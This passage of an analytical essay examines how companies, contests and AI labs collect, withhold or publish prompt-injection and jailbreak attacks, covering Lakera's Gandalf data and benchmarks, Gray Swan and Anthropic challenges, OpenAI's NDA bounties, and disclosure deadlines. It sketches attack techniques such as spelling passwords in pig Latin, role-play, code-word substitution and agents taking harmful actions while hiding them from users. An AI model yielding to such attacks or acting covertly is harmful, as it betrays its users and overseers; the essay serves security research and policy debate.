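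On the first of the original seven levels, the model has no instruction to keep the password secret. Later levels add that instruction, then a check that blocks any reply containing the exact password, then a second language model that reads the conversation for leaks, so players have to adapt their attacks. A player blocked by the password check might ask for the password in pig Latin or one letter at a time. A list of attacks copied from a forum contains much less of this adaptation.

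The game also produces labelled data. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) points out that entering the right password shows that the attack worked, so nobody has to judge the model's replies. The label is slightly inexact, because a player can piece the password together from several replies, and then the success can't be attributed to a single message.

Lakera released a beta version of Lakera Guard in August 2023. Startupticker's *Lakera goes live after 10m round to secure generative AI applications* reports that the product runs on a proprietary database combining data from Gandalf, open-source databases and Lakera's own research. In announcing a $20 million funding round, Lakera (2024) said that Gandalf's data "keeps Lakera's software up to date". According to Mugglehead's *Zurich's Lakera raises millions to protect LLMs from malicious prompts*, Lakera's chief executive,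 David Haber, told TechCrunch that the company's models continuously learn from large numbers of interactions what malicious ones look like. Players' attempts clearly went into the product, but these statements do not include their share of the training data or a measure of how much they improved the product.

### Counting to 80 million

Published figures for the size of Lakera's corpus differ. Maginative's *AI Security Startup Lakera Raises $10M to Protect Enterprise AI Applications* put the database behind Lakera Guard at more than 30 million in 2023. In July 2024, Lakera credited Gandalf with more than 50 million "data points". Pfister and colleagues, who worked at Lakera, later gave a lower figure of over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Either a data point is broader than a prompt or a guess, or one of the last two figures is wrong.

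The count of 40 million includes guesses typed into the password box, which are not attacks on the model. It also includes failed attempts and repeats, since thousands of players must have passed the first level by simply asking for the password.

Lakera also said in its 2024 announcement that the database was growing by "100 thousands of uniquely new attacks every day". Elsewhere, Lakera gives an average of about 107,000 prompts a day. Unless the game was much busier than average at the time, nearly every prompt would have had to be an attack unlike any earlier one. That is hard to believe, because all the players have the same goal.

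### What Check Point bought

Check Point, a large Israeli security company, announced on 16 September 2025 that it was buying Lakera. Check Point (2025) lists four strengths of Lakera's platform: protection designed for AI from the start, performance, coverage of more than 100 languages, and "continuous intelligence" powered by Gandalf's "80 million-plus adversarial patterns".

Check Point did not disclose the price at the time. The widely repeated figure of $300 million is an estimate in CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*. Five months later, Check Point (2026) reported that it had completed the purchase for about $190 million in net cash. Both figures may be right, because net cash normally excludes any cash the acquired company held and would not include payment in shares. The estimate may also have been too high.

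Neither figure shows what the data was worth, because Check Point also got about 70 staff, two products and a customer list that includes Dropbox. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Check Point's goodwill and other intangible assets rose from $1,897 million to $2,118 million during 2025. A bought database would normally count as an intangible asset, but the balance sheet combines such assets with goodwill, the part of a purchase price that the buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. It therefore gives no separate value for the corpus.

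There is some evidence on each side. Check Point looked at more than 20 start-ups before it chose Lakera, according to CTech. Lakera's game, which has more than a million players, is also harder for a rival to copy than a classifier. But Check Point's chief executive cited AI-native security, precision and speed as reasons for the choice, and did not mention data. The corpus may contribute to the precision.

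Even if the whole $190 million had been for the data, Check Point would have paid only about $2.40 per data point. 0DIN pays up to $500 for a single low-severity jailbreak. The gap is large mainly because 0DIN checks that each submission is original and works on a current model, while most of Lakera's data points are raw attempts. The $2.40 figure does not show that the data was the main reason for the purchase, since dividing the same price by the 70 staff gives $2.7 million each.

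### What Lakera has published

Lakera's largest release of new research data came with *Gandalf the Red*. For five weeks in October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a modified version of the game. They randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks (an open-ended chatbot, a text summariser or a chatbot that talks about wizards), and shuffled the order of the middle levels. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users and removed those that an automated detector flagged for personal information.

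Lakera lists 11 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One is a 13-row file with no apparent connection to prompt attacks.

| Dataset | Rows | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| gandalf-rct | 339,000 | The randomised experiment |
| Four related sets | 18,000 to 423,000 each | Processed versions of the experiment's data |
| gandalf-rct-user | 19,100 | Harmless prompts for the same experiment, with replies |
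| mosscap_prompt_injection | 279,000 | A separate red-teaming contest |
| Two small Gandalf sets | 1,140 in total | Selected prompts from the game |
| b3-agent-security-benchmark-weak | 630 | Weaker attacks on AI agents |

The 279,000 rows from Mosscap and the 279,675 prompts in the paper come from different games, despite the similar counts. The paper's main file has 339,000 rows, and the extra 59,000 or so may be password guesses.

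Lakera has published a very small part of what it collected. The 279,675 prompts are about 0.35% of 80 million data points, or 0.7% of 40 million prompts and guesses. All the rows of attack data on the page add up to about 1.2 million, or 1.5% of 80 million, but that total counts many of the experiment's prompts several times.

The published share of distinct attacks could be considerably higher. If three quarters of the 80 million were guesses and repeats, 20 million would remain and the paper's prompts would be 1.4% of them, without removing repeats from the published set. Even a correct percentage would not measure how much other defenders are missing, because the millionth attempt to extract a password probably improves a classifier much less than the thousandth. Lakera could measure this by training one classifier on the public data and another on all its data, then comparing them on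 attacks from outside the game.

The published sample has already been useful. Pfister and colleagues sent a set of its attacks to three defences and found that only 14.5% were blocked by all three. This means that the defences tend to catch different attacks and work better in combination. They also estimated that ending a session after three flagged prompts would stop 75% of the attacks that got past all the defences, though it would also inconvenience some legitimate users.

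Safety is a weak reason for withholding the rest. Most of the attacks extract a made-up password from a game, and Pfister and colleagues argue that openness leads to better security. Their licence for the published data forbids offensive use without the consent of the system's owner. Privacy is a better reason, since players may type personal information into the chatbot, and someone would have to remove it. The commercial reason is stronger still, because Lakera and Check Point advertise the corpus as an advantage over competitors.

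Gandalf's data also covers only password extraction, and Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can show about other applications. Lakera's next large collection covered a wider range of attacks, but Lakera released even less of it.

### The b3 benchmark

In October 2025, Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, introduced the backbone breaker benchmark (b3), which tests the language model at the centre of an AI agent. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes ten imaginary applications, including a travel planner and a coding assistant, each with three levels of defence. The benchmark freezes each application when the model reads the attacker's text, and scores from 0 to 1 how far the model's response achieves the attacker's aim.

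The attacks came from another game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker. In a closed trial, 947 players produced 194,331 attacks, and here Lakera did count only distinct ones. Of these, 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded, so a total of attempts can be far larger than the number of working attacks.

Bazinska and colleagues sent every successful attack to all seven models in the game and averaged its scores. They kept the best seven attacks for each of the 30 combinations of application and level. They used these 210 attacks as a benchmark to rank 34 models and withheld all 210 from the public dataset.

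The paper's abstract promises the benchmark, dataset and code, but its ethics statement limits the release to a "lower quality version" of the attacks. Inspect Evals' *b3* provides the code and explains that each attack appears three times in the data, once for each level, so the 630 public rows contain 210 weaker attacks. Lakera's Hugging Face page lists no other b3 data, so the remaining attacks, about 194,000, appear to be private too.

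| | Withheld set | Public set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 210 | 210 |
| Mean score across models and levels | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The public attacks score about a third as high as the withheld ones. A developer who runs the public version will probably get a much better result than the published ranking would give, so the two aren't comparable. Bazinska and colleagues found that their ranking was fairly stable across different selections of attacks, but that attack quality affected it most.

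Lakera says it withheld the strongest attacks because criminals might misuse them and developers might tune their models to the test. It also says the attacks are closely tailored to the ten applications and lose much of their strength elsewhere. If so, the risk of misuse is modest, and the worry about tuning is the better justification. Lakera also planned to contact the affected model developers before releasing any data, so that they could fix their models.

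Under this arrangement, outsiders get the method, the code and some examples, but not the items that make the test hard. b3 also involves less of a conflict of interest than Lakera's other benchmark, because it ranks language models, which Lakera does not sell.

### PINT, a test whose owner competes in it

The Prompt Injection Test, or PINT, compares products that detect prompt injections, including Lakera Guard. Lakera built the first version from 3,007 English inputs in five categories:

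- prompt injections from public datasets
- prompt injections from Lakera's proprietary database
- "hard negatives", which are harmless but contain words or patterns typical of attacks
- genuine user messages to chatbots
- public documents from the internet

The last three categories measure false positives. Lakera says that the ratio of harmless to malicious inputs is close to what it sees in real traffic. But the test is too small to measure very low false positive rates well. Even if all 3,007 inputs were harmless, a rate of 0.1% would mean only about three wrongly flagged messages.

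Lakera publishes the evaluation code and results for its PINT benchmark but withholds the inputs to prevent overfitting, which here means vendors training on the test items. *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* argues that vendors have overfitted to all the public benchmarks so much that the scores are no longer informative. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Lakera also says it can produce new versions of the dataset if vendors overfit to PINT.

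The worry is reasonable, since there is evidence that detectors score better on sources they trained on. But PINT is only partly protected, because one category comes from public datasets and the proprietary category includes some items from a Gandalf dataset that Lakera had already published. Any vendor could have trained on these without seeing PINT.

To get a score on the public list of results, a vendor has to contact Lakera, which is a competitor, or follow its instructions for contributors. Researchers and vendors who want to help improve the data can ask for access to it. If Lakera runs the vendor's detector on the hidden inputs, it learns in detail where a competitor's product fails. If the vendor runs the test itself, it sees the inputs and could train on them.

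Lakera calls PINT "neutral", but it chose the inputs, decided which ones count as attacks, and holds the only complete copy unless it has shared one. It also uses PINT to test its own product. None of this shows that Lakera rigged the test, but customers have to trust it on points that it could have let someone else check.

### What "never directly trained" rules out

Lakera responds to the conflict of interest by promising that it does not "directly" train Lakera Guard on PINT's inputs and never will. If Lakera keeps this promise, its detector cannot simply have memorised the answers, which is the crudest form of cheating. Keeping the inputs secret is supposed to prevent competitors from doing the same.

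The promise still allows Lakera to train on similar inputs. The proprietary items in PINT come from the same database that powers Lakera Guard. If Lakera sets aside 500 attacks for the test and trains on thousands of others from the same players, it keeps the promise, but its detector has been trained on that style of attack and a competitor's has not.

Suppose half the attacks in a test come from a database that one vendor used to train its detector. That detector and a competitor's each catch 80% of unfamiliar attacks, but the vendor's catches 95% of attacks that resemble its training data. It will score 87.5% overall, while the competitor's will score 80%. The higher score reflects better protection only if customers face attacks like those in the database.

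Without training on PINT, Lakera could also build several versions of Lakera Guard and release the one with the best score, or adjust the blocking threshold until the score improved. Repeated selection like this fits a product to a test almost as surely as training does. There is no evidence that Lakera does this, but the word "directly" does not rule it out.

Outsiders cannot easily check even the narrow promise, because they would need both the test inputs and Lakera Guard's training data. Other detectors are also hard to check. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined a range of prompt injection detectors for overlap between training and test data, and found only two whose developers had published enough for an audit.

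Lakera could make PINT more credible without publishing it. It could report scores separately for the public and proprietary attacks, so readers could see whether any lead Lakera Guard has comes mostly from Lakera's own data. It could also replace its proprietary attacks with attacks from several vendors, or let an outside body hold the inputs and test every product on them, including Lakera Guard.

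### Independent tests and the vendors who stay away

Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, set out to independently test tools that filter a language model's inputs and outputs. They found 13, nine closed-source and four open-source. They downloaded the open tools and asked the makers of the closed ones for trial access, but too few of those makers took part, so they could evaluate only seven tools. If those seven included all four open tools, they included only three of the nine closed ones.

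Palit and Woods named Lakera Guard, one of the seven, and ProtectAI's LLM Guard the two best tools overall. This is better evidence for Lakera's product than a high score on PINT would be, since Lakera did not choose the test. The researchers wrote some attacks by hand and generated others automatically, some of them for specific settings such as a banking assistant. They also included 662 prompts from a public dataset by the company Deepset, which might have been in some of the tools' training data.

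The result covers only seven of the 13 tools, so it doesn't show that Lakera Guard was the best product on the market. Vendors who expect to do badly have more reason to refuse, so those seven may well be better than the average of the 13. A buyer can't tell whether a missing vendor has a weak product or was too busy to answer. Palit and Woods recommend more transparency from closed-source providers.

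Buyers must rely on vendors' own figures. In its announcement, Check Point claims detection rates above 98% and false positive rates below 0.5% for Lakera's platform, but doesn't name the test. In the example service from section 1, a false positive rate of 0.5% would still block about 5,000 harmless messages a day. A buyer would want to know which harmless messages the vendor used to measure that rate.

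Public datasets, the obvious alternative, have serious flaws. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) reviews a dozen of them. HiddenLayer sells AI security and competes with Lakera, but it agrees with Lakera that public datasets go stale as defenders train on them, which inflates detection rates. The review also finds that many datasets mix real attacks with merely offensive requests, and that too many come from hacking contests with narrow goals. It advises against using Lakera's Mosscap data as a benchmark because the data is unlabelled, repetitive and aimed at a single objective. It advises caution with the Deepset data that Palit and Woods used, which consists mainly of attempts to provoke politically biased answers.

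HiddenLayer nevertheless concludes that publicly accessible benchmarks "remain essential for transparency and broader accessibility". Critics can at least find the flaws in a public dataset, as HiddenLayer did with Mosscap, but nobody outside Lakera could review PINT the same way without Lakera's permission.

HiddenLayer has its own commercial interest here, since it recommends protective models and red-teaming from independent companies like itself. It does not publish its most dangerous attacks either, because it fears helping attackers. But its support for public benchmarks is not purely self-serving, because they also let customers compare it with its competitors.

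## Contests and laboratory bounties: who keeps the attacks

Gandalf's players wrote their attacks without pay, and Lakera kept most of them private. Universities, security companies and AI laboratories also invite outsiders to break AI systems, often for money. Some organisers have published every attempt, while others have published only a summary or bound participants to secrecy.

### Contests that released their data

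In the online game Tensor Trust, each player guards a pretend bank account by giving instructions to a language model. The model must output "access granted" only when it receives the player's secret code, and other players try to get the same output without the code. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (*Tensor Trust*, 2024) released 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences, leaving out only a few entries that broke the game's terms. About half of the attacks (294,680) were distinct.

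Each record contains the attack, the defence it targeted, the model's output, the outcome, the time and an identifier for the player. Researchers can therefore follow one player's attempts in order and see how a failed attack became a successful one.

Toyer and colleagues also turned the first 127,000 attacks into two small benchmarks. One tests whether an attacker can override a model's instructions. To build it, they kept attacks that had succeeded at least once and that players had tried against more than one account. They paired these at random with good defences, kept the pairs in which the attack worked against at least two of three models, and removed unfair cases by hand, which left 775 items. The other benchmark tests whether an attacker can extract the secret code, and has 569 items. Both also check that the model still accepts the correct code, because otherwise a model could get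 a perfect score by refusing everyone.

The game also illustrates a risk of openness. Players copied good attacks that others had used on them, and over nine weeks the most popular approach changed from demanding access, to a role-play, to a rare word that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo. A public corpus could spread methods among criminals in the same way. Toyer and colleagues also found that strategies from the game made it easier to attack real applications. Still, players were trying to elicit a harmless phrase, and some attacks relied on quirks of a model that is long out of date.

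In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, more than 2,800 people competed for over $35,000 in cash by trying to make models such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT disobey their instructions. The organisers released an anonymised dataset of the more than 600,000 submissions, according to Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024).

Microsoft's contest, LLMail-Inject, was closer to a real product. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant that reads a user's inbox, trying to make it take an action the user had not asked for. The prize pool was $10,000, and 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes how the organisers released all of them along with the contest's code. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025), one purpose of the contest was to teach the wider community about indirect prompt injection,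 which a private dataset would have done little to achieve.

Organisers who want to publish need the participants' permission, which takes little effort to get in advance. In 2024, SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, held a contest that produced 137,063 chats. The organisers warned participants in the rules and the chat window that their messages could be "open-sourced by the competition organizers". As they explain in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, they then published the data under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use.

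Outsiders can reuse all of this data without asking permission. Developers have sorted HackAPrompt's prompts by type of attack, so a classifier can learn the type as well as whether the attack worked. Microsoft's organisers reran defences on the attacks they had collected, and anyone with a new defence can do the same and compare the results. The comparison probably favours the new defence, because participants were adapting their attacks to the old ones. HiddenLayer complains that contest data tends to have one narrow goal, which is also true of Tensor Trust, where every attack tries to get the same two words or the code that unlocks them.

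### Gray Swan's private benchmark

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger contest with a prize pool of $171,800 from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it alongside laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Each model acted as an agent in 44 simulated settings, such as an assistant with access to medical records. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules.

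Gray Swan then built a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming) from the successful attacks. The benchmark includes up to five attacks for each combination of model and setting, 4,700 in all. The maximum was 4,840, so the large majority of combinations must have supplied all five.

According to the paper's abstract, ART will be released, but the plan in the body is narrower. Gray Swan would publish the test cases and maintain ART as a private leaderboard, updated through later contests. A developer could learn its model's score without seeing the attacks. Gray Swan's reasons are that criminals might use known attacks and developers might overfit their models to them. Gray Swan's business presumably also benefits if laboratories have to come to it for a score.

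The results make the worry about misuse credible, because a criminal with the full set of ART attacks would not have needed much skill. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the settings and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. Most of the agents broke their rules in nearly every setting when given 10 to 100 ART attacks per setting.

But the results also strengthen the case for sharing the attacks with other defenders. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. A developer with a weak model could therefore learn a lot from attacks on another developer's more robust one.

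### Splitting one corpus between the public, laboratories and governments

Gray Swan divided up the data from its next contest more explicitly. That contest, held in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a prize pool of $40,000. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

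| Recipient | What it gets |
|---|---|
| The public | The test kit without the attacks, plus 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model |
| Anyone who asks | An evaluation on a benchmark of 2,679 attacks |
| Partner laboratories | All attack data on their own models and on open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute and US CAISI | The full dataset |

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, and CAISI is the US government's centre for AI standards. The 95 public attacks are 1.1% of the successful ones. Gray Swan chose them because none worked on any closed model, which makes them about as safe to publish as a working attack can be, but also of little use to a firm that builds on Claude or GPT. Lakera made a similar choice when it published only the weaker attacks from b3.

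The arrangement gives each laboratory the attacks that concern it most, and a developer that only wants a score does not have to join anything. But laboratories do not receive the attacks on their rivals' closed models, which is a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. If attacks on robust models transfer best, as they did in the earlier contest, those that beat Claude would be especially useful to Google, but according to the table, only Anthropic and the two governments receive them.

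Gray Swan could fix this by sending each laboratory only those attacks on rivals' models that also work on its own model. It has already run transfer tests across all 13 models, so it knows which of the tested attacks these are. The rival would lose very little, since the recipient would learn only that both models have the same flaw.

Partner laboratories receive the contest's attacks on open-weight models. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners. The contest also included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Unless these three companies were partners too, they lack working attacks on their own models that their American competitors now have.

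Gray Swan has since repeated the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection and other laboratories are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against production agents. The 2025 contests used simulated tools and websites. An attack that works on an agent in public use is more dangerous to publish, at least until the agent's developer has fixed the flaw, so the sponsors will have a better reason to keep the attacks secret.

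### Anthropic's challenge and Pliny's demand

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the guardrails that protect Claude. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

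The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Four participants or teams got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the challenge, and eventually paid the four a total of $55,000.

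Anthropic published the winners' names, the number of people who passed each level and the most successful types of attack, such as using codes or replacing harmful words with innocent ones, but it did not release the attacks themselves. It asked participants to follow its responsible disclosure policy. It also admitted that its automatic grader had made mistakes, though re-running the grader would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

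This last decision led to a public dispute with Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. On Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny recalls getting through about four levels before hitting a fault in the interface. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported at the time that the fault let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model. According to Latent Space, Pliny then called on Anthropic to open-source the data it was collecting and did not compete for the $30,000 in prizes.

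Pliny had a reasonable complaint. Anthropic estimates that participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and calls the data they produced "invaluable". The $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, but four winners received all of it. Everyone else worked for free, and other developers, whose models might have the same weaknesses, got only the summary.

A few months later, Pliny got open data from another contest. HackAPrompt 2.0, sponsored by OpenAI, began in 2025. The launch newsletter, Learn Prompting's *NEW*, lists a $50,000 track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats and a $60,000 track that includes AI agents. The contest also had a Pliny track, and HackAPrompt reports that it open-sourced every submission to that track. An organiser can therefore decide track by track whether to release submissions, rather than treating a password game the same way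 as a question about nerve agents.

### OpenAI's bounties and the present terms

OpenAI's bounties for biological risks are much more secretive. In July 2025, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's safety questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI chose who could take part. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) repeated the rewards and the secrecy clause a month later.

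OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the challenge to five questions but kept the $25,000 reward and the clause. In the latest terms, dated 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, and the programme has covered GPT-5.6 since then. OpenAI says it will announce later changes of scope to its researchers. The announcement gives no end date for the duty of secrecy.

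Anthropic's continuing bounty is also by invitation. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a round that closed on 18 May 2025. Four days later, Anthropic moved that round's participants into a successor program that also tests the Constitutional Classifiers.

| Programme | Organiser or sponsor | Participants | Attacks | Prizes | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
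| Tensor Trust | University researchers | Open to all | 563,349 | Game money | Nearly everything |
| HackAPrompt 1.0 | Learn Prompting | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | Over $35,000 | Anonymised submissions |
| LLMail-Inject | Microsoft | 839 | 208,095 distinct | $10,000 | Everything |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | UK institute and laboratories | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | $171,800 | Test cases planned, attacks private |
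| Gray Swan, late 2025 | UK institute and laboratories | 464 | 272,000 | $40,000 | Test kit and 95 attacks |
| Anthropic's challenge | Anthropic | 339 | Over 300,000 exchanges | $55,000 | Summary and winners |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | OpenAI | By invitation | Under NDA | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Under NDA |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because some include repeats and most include failures. But they suggest that organisers don't need secrecy to attract people or to afford the attacks. HackAPrompt paid about six cents per prompt and LLMail-Inject about five, and both gave the data away. Gray Swan's spring contest paid less than $3 in prizes for each successful attack. Organisers have other costs, and contest entries don't have to meet 0DIN's standards. Even so, the argument that a holder must sell its attacks to pay for more is weaker for a contest than for 0DIN.

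### What participants and outsiders lose

A researcher who signs OpenAI's NDA and discovers a new technique during the test could not describe it in a paper, use the prompts to train a public classifier, or warn another developer whose model fell to the same attack. The loss of credit can also matter to a career. According to HackAPrompt's website, Valen Tagliabue won its first contest, later won money in Anthropic's challenge, and now works full-time in red-teaming. Anthropic published Tagliabue's name but kept the attacks private, which shows that a laboratory can credit researchers without releasing the data.

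The $50,000 may be fair pay for accepting these restrictions, but OpenAI pays it only for a complete success, with smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. Someone who spends a month on the challenge and fails also has to keep quiet, although failed attempts would be useful evidence. The public would have good reason to trust the safeguard if 200 skilled people had each tried for 50 hours without success, but not if only five had tried. Anthropic published figures of this kind for both its private bounty and its public challenge.

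Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking repairs. Anyone can test whether a Tensor Trust attack still works on a new model, but only OpenAI and the finder can test a winning biology prompt, and the finder may not report the result. A laboratory could block the exact wording of an attack, leave the underlying weakness in place and announce that it had fixed the problem. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but outsiders could not detect it under the present terms.

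*Anthropic* (2026), a report on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, covers a complaint made in December 2026 by an independent AI security researcher, who says that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic does not answer emails about it. In July, the researcher and collaborators at CERT, a reporting centre, had described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may have judged the flaw minor. But because the researcher was free to speak, others can ask Anthropic about it.

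### Dangerous answers and reusable methods

Laboratories have a serious reason to withhold attacks from these bounties. The universal jailbreaks produce detailed help with biological or chemical weapons, and a laboratory should not publish that help in the name of openness. Unlike a password leaked in Gandalf, one good answer about a nerve agent might harm people. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic worries universal jailbreaks could let "non-experts" carry out scientific processes that would otherwise be beyond them.

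Much of the danger is in the model's answer, but an organiser can remove both the answer and the question before publication. If the jailbreak was written around one request, little that is harmful might be left. A universal jailbreak works with any question, so publishing the template alone would still give attackers the dangerous part. Laboratories are therefore right to withhold a universal jailbreak for as long as it works.

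That argument does not cover everything under the NDA. In Anthropic's challenge, nearly all of the 300,000 exchanges must have fallen short of a universal jailbreak. Many of them would be good training data for another developer's classifier, which needs to recognise an attack whether or not it succeeded against Claude. A failed attempt could still help an attacker if it came close or passed the first few levels, so someone would have to screen the data. Anthropic could start by sharing attempts that failed at the first question. With so many exchanges, most of the screening would have to be automatic, which would take some money but no new research.

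The case for secrecy should also weaken over time. The challenge used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor to the classifiers that participants attacked. But attack methods can remain useful after the systems they beat are replaced. Pliny started the challenge with a modified version of a template written for an earlier Claude model, although Anthropic had trained heavily against the original template. Because of the interface fault, it is unclear how far the modified version got. The example also supports publishing, because Pliny posts templates openly and believes that laboratories train on them.

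Pliny also argues that an experienced attacker who finds one model well defended will quickly switch to another. If so, OpenAI protects its own users and reputation when it buys a jailbreak and fixes it alone, but it may do little to stop someone who wants to make a weapon and can use a different model. The more seriously one takes the danger of models helping people make biological weapons, the stronger the reason to share the attack with every capable developer.

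Laboratories also have a commercial reason for secrecy, largely separate from concerns about weapons. In 2026, the US government placed an export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak. According to a news report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one way for Anthropic to get the control lifted was to make sure nobody could jailbreak its models, though this might be impossible. When a single public jailbreak can lose a company part of its market, its managers will want an NDA whatever the jailbreak does. Punishing companies in this way for disclosed flaws is likely to reduce the number that governments hear about.

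### Reporting to every affected developer

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a middle course in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want people who find flaws in AI systems to report them on a standard form, and developers to run broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also call for shared infrastructure to pass each report to every developer it may affect, since jailbreaks often transfer between companies' models. Software security has had similar coordinating centres for decades.

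Their proposal separates the question of whether the public should see an attack from the question of whether other developers should, which an NDA treats as one. Suppose a participant in OpenAI's bounty finds a universal jailbreak that also works on Claude and Gemini. Under the published terms, the participant can tell only OpenAI, so Anthropic and Google depend on OpenAI to pass it on. OpenAI could add one sentence to the NDA that lets finders report the jailbreak to other affected developers through an agreed channel, while still keeping it from the public.

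The main difficulty is deciding who counts as affected. Sending a biological jailbreak to fifty companies would create fifty possible sources of a leak, and some companies might be unable to use it. The developer of an open-weight model can train the next version to resist an attack but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. A coordinator could reduce the risk by testing the attack on each developer's model, sending the full text only to developers whose models it works on, and giving the rest a general description. Gray Swan's transfer tests show that this is practical for a dozen or so models.

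Reports to developers would not restore the participants' credit or let the public check a fix. To do that, an NDA would need an end date, at least for failed attempts and for methods that no longer work on any current model. As with 0DIN's hidden reports, the data's holder should not be the only judge of whether a method still works. The UK and US institutes already hold the full data from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, so they could check this without seeing anything new.

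## How long prompt injection flaws in products are kept secret

Contest participants agree in advance to rules and NDAs that determine what they may publish, but researchers who find prompt injection flaws in products independently usually sign nothing. Most follow coordinated disclosure, with timetables that were established in software security long before chatbots.

### The clocks inherited from software security

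CERT/CC, the coordination centre of the Computer Emergency Response Team (section 1), sets the shortest of the well-known deadlines. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has a patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard.

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows twice as long, giving a maker 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. If the maker promises a fix within 14 days after the deadline, the team may wait for it, but still publishes by day 120. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. Some security firms allow more time. VulnCheck's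 *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days with no extensions, and 0DIN allows the same for applications but sets no limit for models.

For over a decade before it set deadlines, Google let vendors choose when flaws were made public. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had reported under its 90-day rule by July 2025, it published only 95 without a patch. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. The deadline may not be the only cause, since vendors had other reasons to improve and few would ignore a report from Google. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so they may have responded faster partly by delaying work on other researchers' findings.

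In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. It names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explains that a fix often reaches users late because firms that build on the faulty component do not know it is coming. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 reports from that year as resolved, in a median of 42 days. Another six had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Without the trial, outsiders would not have known about the delays until the team published the flaws.

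Early notices could also help users of AI products. A company that knew of an open report on the email assistant it uses could restrict what the assistant reads until the fix arrives. Early notice is riskier here than for a phone's graphics driver, though, because many people can look for a prompt injection once they know which product has one.

### Why a deadline speeds up repairs

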